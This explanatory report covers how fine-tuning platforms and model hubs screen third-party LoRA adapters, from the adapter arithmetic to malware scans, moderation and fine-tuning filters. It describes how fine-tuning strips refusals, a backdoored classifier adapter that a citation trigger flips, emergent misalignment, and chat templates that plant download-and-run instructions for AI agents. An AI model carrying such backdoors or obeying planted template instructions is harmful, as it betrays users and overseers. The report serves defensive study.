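# Safety screening of third-party LoRA adapters on fine-tuning platforms

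## What a LoRA adapter is and how one can be harmful

A LoRA adapter is a small add-on file that customizes a large AI model, for example by fitting a chatbot to the vocabulary of insurance claims or making an image generator draw in a particular style. Some adapters remove a model's safeguards, hide behavior that a secret phrase switches on, or are made to produce illegal images. Safety screening is the practice of checking third-party adapters for such problems before a company runs them or a website distributes them. Screening is difficult because an adapter consists of thousands or millions of numbers, and nobody can tell what they do by reading them.

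A developer trains a large base model once, at great expense, and other people fine-tune it by continuing the training on a smaller set of examples so that it does a particular job better. Full fine-tuning changes all of the base model's numbers (its weights) and produces a second model as large as the first. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids this. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) froze the base model's weights and trained a small correction to use alongside them. This correction, saved in its own file, is the LoRA adapter.

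### The arithmetic of an adapter

Most of a model's weights sit in large tables of numbers, or matrices. A layer of the model takes a list of numbers x, multiplies it by its matrix W, and hands the result to the next step. LoRA leaves W alone and adds an update matrix, ΔW, so that the layer computes

h = Wx + ΔWx, where ΔW = BA.

If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The user chooses r, called the rank, which is usually far smaller than d or k. A reduces its input to r numbers before B acts on them, so the update can change at most r independent directions. Training begins with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so ΔW starts at zero and the customized model starts out identical to the base model. Hu and colleagues multiply the update by a constant, α/r, mainly to avoid retuning the training settings whenever they change the rank.

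A LoRA update stores far fewer numbers than the matrix it modifies. An update of rank r stores r × (inputs + outputs) numbers (*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, 2023). A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 entries, while a rank-16 update to it stores 16 × 8,192 = 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% as many. For GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues used rank 4 on two kinds of matrix and cut the file for each customized version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Rank 16 is a common choice today. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, covers 63,288 image-generation adapters collected from a large hosting platform. Of those with a readable rank, 47.4% used rank 16.

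A user can also merge an adapter into its base model by computing W + BA once and storing the sum. This leaves no separate adapter file to inspect, although anyone who has the original W can recover the update by subtraction. The individual entries of B and A don't mean much, because doubling every entry of B and halving every entry of A gives the same product. Analyzing the product ΔW = BA makes more sense, and the standard tool for that is the singular value decomposition.

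This decomposition rewrites a matrix as a sum of simple operations. Each operation maps one input direction (a right singular vector) to one output direction (a left singular vector) and stretches it by an amount called the singular value. Singular values are listed from largest to smallest. For example, the matrix with rows (0, 3) and (1, 0) maps the input (0, 1) to (3, 0), a stretch of 3, and the input (1, 0) to (0, 1), a stretch of 1. Its singular values are therefore 3 and 1, and its leading left singular vector, the output direction with the largest stretch, is (1, 0). Replacing the 1 in the matrix with a 0 leaves only the stronger operation. The matrix then has rank 1 and equals the column (3, 0) times the row (0, 1), which is a LoRA update BA of the smallest possible rank.

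A rank-16 update has at most 16 nonzero singular values, however big the matrix. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) uses this to shrink each rank-r update to an r-by-r core with the same nonzero singular values, so the decomposition takes very little compute. The paper also computes the largest singular value's share of the total, which is high when one operation dominates the update. In the two-by-two example, the share is 3 out of 4, or 75%.

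Africa and colleagues explain the vectors with a simple example. Suppose an adapter only adds a direction w to the output, with strength γ, when a cue a is present in the input. Then ΔW = γwaᵀ, and the leading left singular vector points along w regardless of the strength or the cue. This is an idealization, since a real adapter does more than one thing at once, but it explains why someone might look for an adapter's subject in its left singular vectors and ignore its overall size.

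### What a screener has to work with

A hosted fine-tuning service trains the customized model itself. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual arrangement, in which the customer uploads example conversations, the company trains the model on its own machines, and the customer gets an address for sending requests to the new model but never sees the weights. According to Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon all offered customer fine-tuning or had announced plans to offer it by January 2024. No one is better placed to screen a customized model than the company that trains it, because it has the training data and the model from both before and after training.

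Other companies run adapters that somebody else has trained. Together AI imports them from Hugging Face or from an uploaded archive. Cloudflare takes files under 300 megabytes with a rank of up to 32, and Fireworks takes ranks from 4 to 64. These companies have the adapter's weights and the base model, so they can run the two together on any test input, but they do not have the training data. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) describes a person who downloads an adapter as being in much the same position, and adds that this person cannot verify who made the adapter and does not know what phrase might set off hidden behavior.

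A hub is a public site where users upload and download models and adapters, such as Hugging Face or Civitai. For each upload, the hub has the files and whatever the uploader wrote about them. Hugging Face's *PEFT checkpoint format* lists what its adapter software saves: a weights file, a configuration file with entries such as the rank and the name of the base model, and a descriptive README that isn't needed to load the adapter. A hub could test every upload by running it, but Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues argue that this is too slow for a large collection and of little use when nobody knows the trigger. Descriptions are a poor substitute because they are often incomplete. In the sample that Africa and colleagues collected, 21% of adapters carried a detailed record of their training, while another 45% came from software that records little beyond the base model, the number of training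 steps and one activating word. Uploaders can also omit or falsify this information.

### Kinds of harm

Chat models refuse certain requests because their developers trained them to, and more training can undo this. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. This cost less than $0.20 on OpenAI's public service, and the resulting model complied with nearly any harmful instruction, including kinds the examples did not cover. Ten other examples, none explicitly toxic, trained the model to put obedience first and had much the same effect. Some people instead edit the weights directly so that the model rarely refuses. The result is called an abliterated model.

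A backdoor is harder to notice because it is behavior that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which can be a particular word, phrase or context. Lelle built one into an adapter trained to label incoming messages as benign or as prompt injections (text that tries to hijack an AI application). Lelle added 25 injections to 546 ordinary training examples. Each injection began with the same citation of a technical standard and was falsely labeled "benign". The adapter labeled 95.7% of normal test messages correctly, the same share as an adapter trained without the poisoned examples, but it labeled every injection in the test set benign when the citation was placed in front. With only ten poisoned examples, the trigger worked on 1.7% of injections. With 25, it worked on average about 53% of the time at rank 8 and 100% of the time at ranks 16 and 32, though accuracy on normal messages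 hardly differed between ranks.

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow task can also make it behave badly on a wide range of unrelated tasks, which is called emergent misalignment. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security holes. When asked ordinary questions unrelated to code, the model sometimes recommended violence or asserted that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The figure was about 50% for a fine-tuned GPT-4.1. The same insecure code did not have this effect when the user in the training examples had explicitly asked for it, for example for teaching, so Betley and colleagues infer that the apparent intent behind the answers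 matters as well as their content.

These models mostly continued to refuse openly harmful requests. Models that the same team had trained to comply with such requests did so, but without a comparable spread of bad behavior. A test that only counts refusals could therefore pass a badly misaligned model. Betley and colleagues also produced versions that misbehave only when a trigger is present, which combines this harm with a backdoor. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the effect varies considerably between test questions, so a short list of questions may miss it. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes earlier work in which a single rank-1 adapter was enough to cause the effect, so an adapter's small size does not rule it out.

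Harmful adapters for image generators are often made specifically to produce harmful images. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports almost 35,000 publicly downloadable models for making pictures of identifiable people without their consent. Most were LoRA adapters, and training one took as little as 15 minutes on a consumer-grade computer. Other adapters are made to produce child sexual abuse material. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British body with legal permission to assess such material, reports in *Harm without limits* (2026) that some are trained on images of known victims. It adds that the files are small enough that people share them privately and run them offline, where no platform can intervene. Screeners cannot simply test such an adapter by generating sample images, because the images may themselves be illegal.

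The last kind of harm comes from loading the adapter file, regardless of how the model behaves. Some weight files use pickle, a Python format that can carry instructions as well as data, and Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* warns that merely loading a malicious one can run arbitrary code on the user's computer. Cloudflare requires adapters to use safetensors, a format designed as a safer alternative, whereas Fireworks also accepts the older .bin files, which rely on pickle.

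### Safeguards lost by accident

Fine-tuning can make a model less safe even when nobody intends it to. Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that popular, harmless training sets weakened refusals, though less than harmful ones did. The most thorough evidence comes from *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), which studied 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models, made using five benign datasets. The study counted refusal as weakened when compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. Refusal weakened in 84 of the 138 versions. Among the 120 versions trained with LoRA, all at rank 16, it weakened in 66.

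The effect on refusal depended mostly on the type of training data. Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers, weakened refusal in all 21 LoRA runs on the seven main models, while school mathematics problems and medical exam questions mostly did not. The exception was OLMo-2-13B, which became 23 to 35 points more compliant after training on the mathematics problems. *RefusalGuard* (2026), however, reports substantial safety losses in two models after LoRA training on the same problems. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, kept its refusals in the experiments by Cao and colleagues. Different training settings or scoring methods may explain the difference. Chance also affects the results. Cao and colleagues repeated each run with three random seeds, and for 4 of the 40 pairs of model and dataset the repeats fell on both sides of the 10-point line.

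Clean training data and an honest customer therefore do not guarantee a safe model. It also follows that no natural boundary separates harmful adapters from harmless ones. Someone has to decide whether a 12-point rise in harmful compliance makes an adapter harmful, and every error rate for a check depends on that decision.

### Measuring a check

Suppose that a check examines 100 adapters known to be harmful and 1,000 known to be harmless, with these invented results:

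| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful adapters | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless adapters | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The detection rate, or true positive rate, is the share of harmful adapters that the check flags. If it flags 90 out of 100, the rate is 90%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless adapters that it wrongly flags. If it flags 50 out of 1,000, the rate is 5%. Both rates are needed to judge a check, since one that flags every adapter has a 100% detection rate. Each rate is calculated within one group, so estimating how many flags will be wrong on a site also requires knowing how rare harmful adapters are there.

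Most checks produce a score and flag any adapter that scores above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful adapters but also flags more harmless ones. Researchers normally choose the threshold on a calibration set, a collection of labeled adapters that they also use to fit the detector. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, they use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful adapter scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. For example, if three harmful adapters score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two harmless ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the harmful adapter scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUROC of 1 means every harmful adapter scores above every harmless one. Even a detector with an AUROC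 of 1 can flag every adapter, or none, if its threshold is badly placed.

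## What public hubs check, and the harmful uploads they have hosted

A public hub receives each adapter as a folder of files, usually from someone it knows nothing about. Hugging Face holds more than 3 million models, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026). With so many to cover, its automatic checks mostly look for malicious code in the files. To find models with a harmful purpose, Hugging Face relies largely on uploaders' descriptions, user reports, and staff who decide what to take down.

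### Scanning the files

Hugging Face keeps every model or adapter in a repository, which is a folder with a record of all changes. Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* explains that the antivirus program ClamAV examines each file whenever someone saves a change. Cisco supplies an updated version of ClamAV, and other companies add their own scanners. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* describes one such partnership, which began in October 2024. In *Hugging Face and VirusTotal collaborate to strengthen AI security*, Carreira and Quintero describe another, which checks the files in over 2.2 million model and dataset repositories against a large malware database.

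Hugging Face users can see scan results before they download a model, according to Australia's online safety regulator (eSafety Commissioner, *Hugging Face*). If a scanner finds something, Hugging Face displays a warning and advises the owner to remove the file, but the scan does not remove it. A file with no result may still be waiting to be scanned, or the scan may have failed.

The best-known danger is pickle, the format that can run code as it loads. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object in memory, and those instructions can call other Python functions, including ones that start programs or contact a server. A safetensors file contains only a header, which lists each matrix's name, shape and position, followed by the numbers themselves. The loader copies the numbers into memory and runs no instructions from the file. It also rejects a file that the listed matrices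 do not fill exactly, so an attacker cannot append a hidden program, as the security researcher Düzgün (2026) points out in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*.

Hugging Face advises people to avoid pickle but concedes it is too widely used to disappear soon. In the meantime, it suggests loading files only from trusted people, who can sign their uploads cryptographically. A signed file can still be unsafe, because the signature only proves who uploaded it.

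Scanners sometimes miss malicious files and flag harmless ones. heise online's *Hugging Face* describes two models with malicious code that three scanners on the site failed to flag, apparently because the uploader had packed the files in an unusual way. JFrog, a software security company that also scans the hub, describes a harmless test file that was labeled "unsafe" even though its name indicates that any detection is a false positive. These are single cases, so they can't be used to estimate the scanners' error rates. The number of flagged files isn't a measure of the number of attacks either. *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, a news item about malicious models on Hugging Face in 2024, suggests that security researchers may have uploaded many of the flagged files themselves.

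A safe weights format does not protect the rest of the repository. A configuration file can direct the loading software to Python files in the same folder, and the software will run them if the user has agreed to trust the repository's code. CERT/CC, which coordinates reports of software flaws, describes a case in which the software saved a repository's code to disk even after the user declined, so a later load might run it.

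A less obvious risk is the chat template, a short program that arranges a conversation into the exact text a language model receives, for example by marking where the user's message begins. It can also insert text that never appears in the chat window. Düzgün notes that models in safetensors format come with such a template in a separate file. An adapter's repository can include one too, so an adapter with harmless weights may come with a harmful template.

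### The malware cases of November 2026

On November 26, 2026, Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and published the results through a project called Malspark. Five were malicious, and their download counts totaled 2,428 by the following day. All five contained full language models rather than LoRA adapters, in GGUF, a file format popular with people who run models on their own computers.

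Two of the models carried a Windows remote access trojan, which gives an outsider control of the computer, in a part of the file that the loading software ignores. The uploader later changed their chat templates so that the models would begin their answers with a command that started the trojan if the user ran it. The other three had templates that added an instruction to download and run a script when the user's message contained a certain phrase. This instruction was aimed at AI agents with access to a computer.

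This resembles a backdoor with a trigger, except that anyone can find the trigger by reading the template. Düzgün's scanning tool can rebuild a clean version of such a file without changing the weights. A detector that examines only weights would therefore have missed all five attacks. A malware scan, meanwhile, cannot show whether a model still refuses harmful requests.

The number of people harmed is unknown and could be far below the 2,428 downloads. Hugging Face counts downloads, and one person can download a model several times. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) attributes 1,946 of the downloads to the two models with the trojan. Copies downloaded before November 26 lacked the command that started the trojan, and someone with a later copy still had to run that command.

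Most of the 3.27 million repositories could not have contained this kind of attack. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) gives the number with GGUF files as 226,310, so the five malicious repositories make up about 1 in 45,000 of those. Five is a minimum because the scan looked for particular tricks, and it doesn't measure how many models have harmful behavior in their weights.

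KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had disabled all five by November 29. This did not affect Ollama, another service for downloading models, where KIberblick found an identical copy of one file the same day. That copy had 173 downloads.

JFrog's case, also from November, involved no working model. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that a new account uploaded what looked like a customized version of Meta's Llama 3.2. The files contained a program for stealing passwords and access keys. JFrog concluded that an AI agent had built the program and tested it on its own machine, which exposed the agent's keys. Five hours later the same account, under a new name, uploaded a repository with no weights. Hugging Face showed no warning for this repository, perhaps because there was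 no pickle file to scan. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of any victim.

In an earlier attack, in May 2026, a repository copied the name and description of a genuine OpenAI release and added a script that installed password-stealing software. It reached Hugging Face's list of trending repositories and showed over 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed it. HiddenLayer, which reported this in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026), thought the download count was probably inflated.

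Neither of these cases involved a LoRA adapter, but an attacker could put the same scripts and templates next to an adapter's weights. A company that runs other people's adapters can avoid much of this risk by keeping only the safetensors file and a few configuration values, such as the rank and the name of the base model.

### What the metadata reveals

A scan for malicious code doesn't show what an adapter is for. The easiest evidence to get is the adapter's metadata: the title, tags and description that the uploader wrote, plus any training record that the software saved in the weights file. The UK AI Security Institute's survey of 63,288 image-generation adapters, by Africa and colleagues, found detailed training records for 21% of them (13,224). These records listed settings such as the learning rate, along with facts about the training images and how often each caption or trigger word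 occurred.

The survey searched these records for signs of a backdoor. A trigger word alone is poor evidence, because makers of image adapters routinely choose an unusual word to call up the subject they trained on. About 12.4% of the adapters with detailed records had a rare trigger word. In 1.9%, the rare word accompanied only a minority of the training images, which could mean that the adapter learned one behavior with the word and another without it. Another 1.6% used regularization, which here means adding ordinary training images so that the model behaves normally without the trigger.

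Only 22 adapters, or 0.2% of those with detailed records, combined a rare trigger with regularization. Someone could use that combination to hide a capability behind a secret word, but DreamBooth, a popular personalization method, also uses it to teach a model to draw a user's dog on request without changing how it draws other dogs. Africa and colleagues did not establish that any of the 22 was a backdoor.

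The survey cannot show that backdoors are rare across the whole platform, either. Almost four fifths of the adapters had no detailed record, and a person hiding a backdoor has reason to delete or falsify one. Africa and colleagues therefore describe only the "overt" form as rare, and they look for evidence in the weights, which the uploader cannot simply rewrite. Neither the 22 suspicious adapters nor the malware incidents provide a confirmed case of a backdoored LoRA in real use. The attackers in the malware incidents used full models or no model at all, and Lelle's backdoored adapter was an experiment.

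### Reports and removals

Users may notice problems that metadata doesn't reveal. Hugging Face's *Moderation* explains that anyone can report a repository by choosing a reason, such as an ethical or legal problem, and writing an explanation. The report opens a public discussion. After reviewing it, staff can ask the uploader for changes, make the repository less prominent, add a "Not for All Audiences" tag, disable or remove it, or suspend the account. This list comes from the company's rules, as quoted in *Hugging Face Content Policy* on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms.

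According to ConductAtlas, the same policy bans content designed to damage systems or gain unauthorized access to them, and content that attempts to generate malicious code. It also prohibits sexual content involving minors and sexual content made without consent. Before posting anything that could help produce child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material, uploaders must take steps to reduce that risk. ConductAtlas also reports that uploaders who disagree with a decision can complain by email.

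It is less clear how actively the company looks for violations. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of language models without safeguards, says that Hugging Face does not proactively restrict such models and intervenes only after a report. The company's head of communications gave a somewhat different account to the news site Transformer in July 2025, saying that the team was "always working on identifying content" that broke its guidelines, including content that users report. According to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, she did not respond when asked whether the company searched for such models itself.

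### Adapters that depict real people

The clearest case involving LoRA adapters began on Civitai, a hub for image generation. In May 2025 Civitai banned models made to reproduce the likeness of real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* attributes the decision to pressure from payment processors and to new laws in the United States and Europe. Civitai then deleted at least 50,000 such models, according to data from Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich.

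Some of Civitai's users had already begun to copy the banned models. In July 2025, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that over 5,000 of them were available on Hugging Face. Most depicted female celebrities. The uploaders gave the repositories names such as "LORA" or "Test model", so visitors could not tell whom a model depicted, and a search for the person's name would not find it. A separate website matched each old Civitai entry to its new location.

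Transformer explains that many of these "models" were LoRA adapters. Judging by their names or descriptions, most of the ones it examined were made for use with pornographic image generators. One model, which had been online for almost five months, was explicitly intended to make sexual content with a teenage-looking likeness of an actress. Transformer sent Hugging Face the addresses of the models in its article, and the company removed some. Others stayed up, as did the main uploaders' accounts.

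Hugging Face's policy partly explains this. 404 Media found nothing in it at the time that explicitly banned models of real people, and an adapter that depicts a politician may serve satire. But the policy did ban sexual content made without consent, and the purpose of the files in Transformer's examples was openly stated. The company could have acted on at least those files without having to work out what an adapter might do.

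A hub could also have recognized the copies despite their new names. Civitai identified each file by its SHA-256 hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents. Renaming a file does not change its hash, so a hub could check every upload against a list of files that other hubs have removed. Such a list would have suited thousands of unaltered copies, but it cannot catch new adapters or copies that have been changed even slightly.

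### Image editors and automatic testing

Some full models can produce such images without any adapter. Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026), in *Unmoderated by Design*, investigated image editors on Hugging Face for the research group AI Forensics. Many of these editors run in Spaces, web apps that let visitors use a model without installing anything. The researchers identified the top nine models behind the most prominent image-editing Spaces, gave each the same AI-generated picture of a person, and asked in one plain sentence for a topless version. Seven of the nine models produced one.

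They also had a language model read the source code of the most-liked Spaces across 14 kinds of generative task. Among those that produce images or video, only 3% checked the output before showing it, and none checked the user's request or picture. This is weak evidence about any filtering outside the app's own code. Still, the seven successes required no attempt to evade a safeguard.

To find out what people ask for, the team put up its own image-editing Spaces, which recorded each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. Over one week it collected 1,081 different requests. A language model classified 73% of them as sexual, and the researchers checked a subset of its classifications. Of the sexual requests, 83% were attempts to undress or otherwise sexualize the person in the picture, and 6.7% targeted a minor. It is unclear how many of the people pictured were real. The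 proportion of sexual requests is more striking because the Spaces did not advertise sexual content, but a few test apps over one week may not represent the whole site.

In an August 5 follow-up on the project page for *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), AI Forensics described a prototype that automatically tests whether a Space can produce non-consensual intimate images. The group ran it on Hugging Face and found Spaces that could. A hub can therefore test behavior automatically in at least some cases, without waiting for a report.

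Adapters are harder to test this way than Spaces, which are already running and accept requests. An adapter does nothing until somebody loads it into the right base model and, often, types the right trigger word.

EU law may give hubs a stronger reason to screen uploads. In June 2026 the European Parliament approved a ban on AI systems designed to make non-consensual intimate images, and on systems that lack reasonable safeguards against making them. EU governments still had to adopt the ban formally when Bouchaud and Semenzin's report appeared in July, but the report expected it to apply from December 2, 2026.

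### Should hubs host abliterated models?

Abliterated language models raise a different problem, because their uploaders usually say what they are. In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic" (a reference to a popular tool for removing safeguards), according to Stokel-Walker's article *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Transformer, 2026). The count leaves out any model whose uploader did not use one of these tags. Abliterated models are ordinarily full models rather than adapters.

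In early October 2026 Hugging Face removed one such model, a version of the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.3 that was labeled in its name as being for offensive cyber use. The same uploader's other abliterated GLM-5.3, which according to the uploader refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests, stayed up, though users had to accept conditions before downloading it. Stokel-Walker found that several models from other uploaders were also advertised for attacks and were still available, including one whose creators said they had tested it on writing ransomware. Hugging Face did not explain why it had removed only one.

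The policy is ambiguous about abliterated models. It bans models *designed* to gain unauthorized access or generate malicious code. An abliterated model will answer a request for malicious code, but it will also answer medical, legal and fictional questions that the original refused, and its maker may have wanted it for those. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed the Heretic tool, says that removing the safeguards just "turns a model into an answering machine."

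Weidmann argues that most demand comes from legitimate research. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey who is otherwise critical of the practice, accepts that security professionals can use unrestricted models to investigate vulnerabilities. When Hugging Face investigated a July 2026 break-in, which by its account left no sign of tampering with public models, the safeguards of leading commercial models blocked parts of the analysis. The company switched to GLM-5.2 on its own computers, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). The incident is a good argument for letting defenders run open-weight models, but a weaker one for abliterated models, because Axios describes GLM-5.2 only as a recent open-weight release.

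Stokel-Walker cites tests by Anthropic in which GLM-5.3 wrote working attacks on known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, the model complied with every harmful request after its safeguards were removed. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits of abliterated models do not outweigh the risks, and adds that nobody controls a model after its release. 何 (2026) reports her objection in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*, a Chinese-language account of the Transformer article.

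Much of the disagreement is about how much difference hosting makes. Removing a model's refusals is fairly easy. Andrew Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that a small part of a model's internals could determine whether it refused, and free tools now automate the removal, so a determined criminal does not need Hugging Face. Woodward accepts this but thinks that offering finished models to everyone is different. That seems right for people who lack the skill or hardware to edit a large model. Hosting matters less for models that have already spread, and Lin and colleagues found a third of the uncensored models they identified on at least one of five other platforms.

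Evidence about actual use is limited. Lin and colleagues identified 52 web applications built on uncensored models, whose uses included erotic role-play, hacking assistance and writing malicious code. They also found 32 related listings on underground forums. Misuse is evidently real, but we cannot tell from these counts whether Weidmann is right about most of the demand. Arditi, who told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn", favors research into ways to let people customize a model without removing nearly all of its restrictions.

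Hugging Face may not set its own upload rules for much longer. In September 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy it for about $12.9 billion. Nvidia's chief executive, Huang, promised to keep the platform open to models from every developer and said Nvidia could help improve safety and model evaluation, but he announced no change to the upload rules. The US Justice Department has since asked how the purchase would affect competition, according to Stan's *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (2026). As of December 4 the companies had not completed the deal but still aimed to do so in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026).

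### Finding uncensored models through their relatives

If a hub wanted to label or remove models without safeguards, searching for tags would miss those whose uploaders don't disclose this. Lin and colleagues developed a method that also considers the model each one was derived from and the datasets used to make it. The description of one model in their study, ToxicHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B, didn't indicate whether it retained any safeguards, but its metadata listed a training dataset known to contain harmful content. When the researchers tested the model, it answered 92.73% of harmful prompts without refusing.

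Their system, UFinder, applies this reasoning to thousands of models at once. It draws a graph in which each model or dataset is a point, and an arrow connects it to anything made from it by fine-tuning, abliteration, merging, compression or copying. UFinder also converts each item's description and configuration into a long list of numbers. A neural network then updates every item's list by mixing in the lists of the items linked to it:

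h′ᵥ = Σᵤ αᵥᵤ W hᵤ

Here hᵤ is the list for a linked item u, W is a matrix that the network learns, and αᵥᵤ is the attention weight that item u has for item v. The attention weights for each item v add up to 1. For example, if a model's links to a toxic dataset and an ordinary base model had weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the dataset would count four times as much as the base model in the result. The network learns how to weight the links from labeled examples, then classifies each model as censored or uncensored.

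The labeled examples included 1,218 uncensored and 1,218 censored models. In tests on labeled models held back from training, UFinder classified 98.85% correctly. Accuracy was 74.18% for a keyword search of the descriptions and 85.43% for the language model Llama 3.3 judging from the metadata. A simpler technique that spreads known labels along the links reached 86.95%, so using the links and descriptions together seems to work best.

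These figures somewhat overstate how well the method works. The labels came mostly from what uploaders had written, so a high score partly measures agreement with the uploaders' own declarations. Half the models in the test set were also uncensored, a far higher share than on a real hub. Hugging Face had about 700,000 language models in mid-2024, and wrongly flagging 1% of that many would produce 7,000 false alarms. For example, UFinder wrongly flagged Llama-3.2-1B, which has had safety training, because its description includes a warning that the model's output can be unpredictable.

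Lin and colleagues applied UFinder to 17,104 language models and classified 11,598 as uncensored. They then tested a sample of 84 of these with 55 harmful prompts and judged all 84 to be uncensored. On average, those models answered 69.29% of the prompts without refusing, compared with 23.12% for 22 models that UFinder had classified as censored. These results are better evidence than the labeled test because they measure behavior. They also show that "uncensored" is a matter of degree, since the sampled models still refused almost a third of the prompts on average.

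Most of the 17,104 candidates came from searches for terms such as "uncensored" and "NSFW", so the study did not cover the whole hub, and its total of 11,598 does not show what share of all models lack safeguards. The total also includes base models such as Mistral-7B-v0.1, which had no safeguards to remove. It combines models made in many ways, so it is not a count of harmful LoRA adapters. Even so, Hugging Face had put its "Not for All Audiences" tag on only 16.52% of the 11,598.

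The same idea could help with adapters, whose standard configuration file names the base model. This would be useful for cases like the celebrity adapters that Transformer examined, because an adapter that reproduces a real person's face is more worrying when its maker intended it for a pornographic image generator. The base model alone proves little, however, because harmless adapters can share a base with harmful ones. The approach also depends on uploaders leaving the links in place. Someone who names a repository "Test model" and writes no description gives a system like UFinder very little information.

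## The checks built into hosted fine-tuning services

When Microsoft and OpenAI fine-tune models for customers, they filter the data before training, then test the finished model and refuse to deploy it if it does badly. Because the tests look at how the model behaves, they work the same way whether the company stores the customization as a LoRA adapter or as a full set of weights.

### From upload to deployment

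OpenAI checks the uploaded files before training and the model afterward, as a job log from February 2026 shows. A customer fine-tuning GPT-4.1 mini posted the log on the company's developer forum, in the thread *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3*. OpenAI's system validated the files in seven seconds and started training three seconds later. It had a finished model after 47 minutes and began to evaluate it against OpenAI's usage policies. The evaluation hit an internal error, two more attempts also failed, and the job ended as "failed" even though the training had worked.

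OpenAI runs its safety test after fine-tuning the model, and the customer can use the model only if it passes. The log also suggests that OpenAI treats a missing test result as a failure.

Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's cloud service for OpenAI's models, follows the same order. Customers can also pause a training job and use the partly trained model, but Microsoft runs the safety evaluation on it first. Otherwise, a customer could avoid the evaluation by pausing just before training ends.

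### Filtering the training data

Azure's filter checks the training data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. If it finds any above a set severity level, the job fails before training starts. The customer learns which categories caused the failure and pays nothing. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes this process for GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4, so the details may differ for newer models.

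Customers cannot adjust the filter, even if they have permission to loosen others. In *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI* ("RAI" stands for "responsible AI"), a post on Microsoft's support forum, Ayala (2025) described an organization that could modify the content filters on its deployed models. Azure rejected the data it wanted to use to train a classifier, citing violence. Ayala wrote that deleting the violent examples was no solution because the classifier needed them. A filter that examines only content flags such data as harmful, even though a model that learns to label violent text correctly is not.

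OpenAI also filters training files. Its error message gives two possible reasons for a rejection: too many examples violate its usage policies, or the file is an attempt to produce outputs that would. In the forum thread *Fine-tuning blocked*, from October 2025, a customer who received this message had already run the data through OpenAI's public moderation tool, which scores text for harmful content. The tool flagged nothing, even at a very sensitive setting, and the same file had worked for fine-tuning GPT-3.5. *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected* describes much the same experience two months earlier. Cohen (2024), in *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't*, reports a similar problem on Azure. Cohen's data came partly from films and television, and Azure rejected it for violence even after Cohen removed every conversation that OpenAI's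 tool flagged.

We cannot estimate the false positive rate from these complaints, because people whose files pass have no reason to post and nobody else has examined the rejected data. The customers may also have expected too much of the public tool, because they used it to score each example or message separately. OpenAI's second reason for rejecting a file seems to concern what the examples would teach a model together, so a file could fail for that reason without containing any passage that looks harmful.

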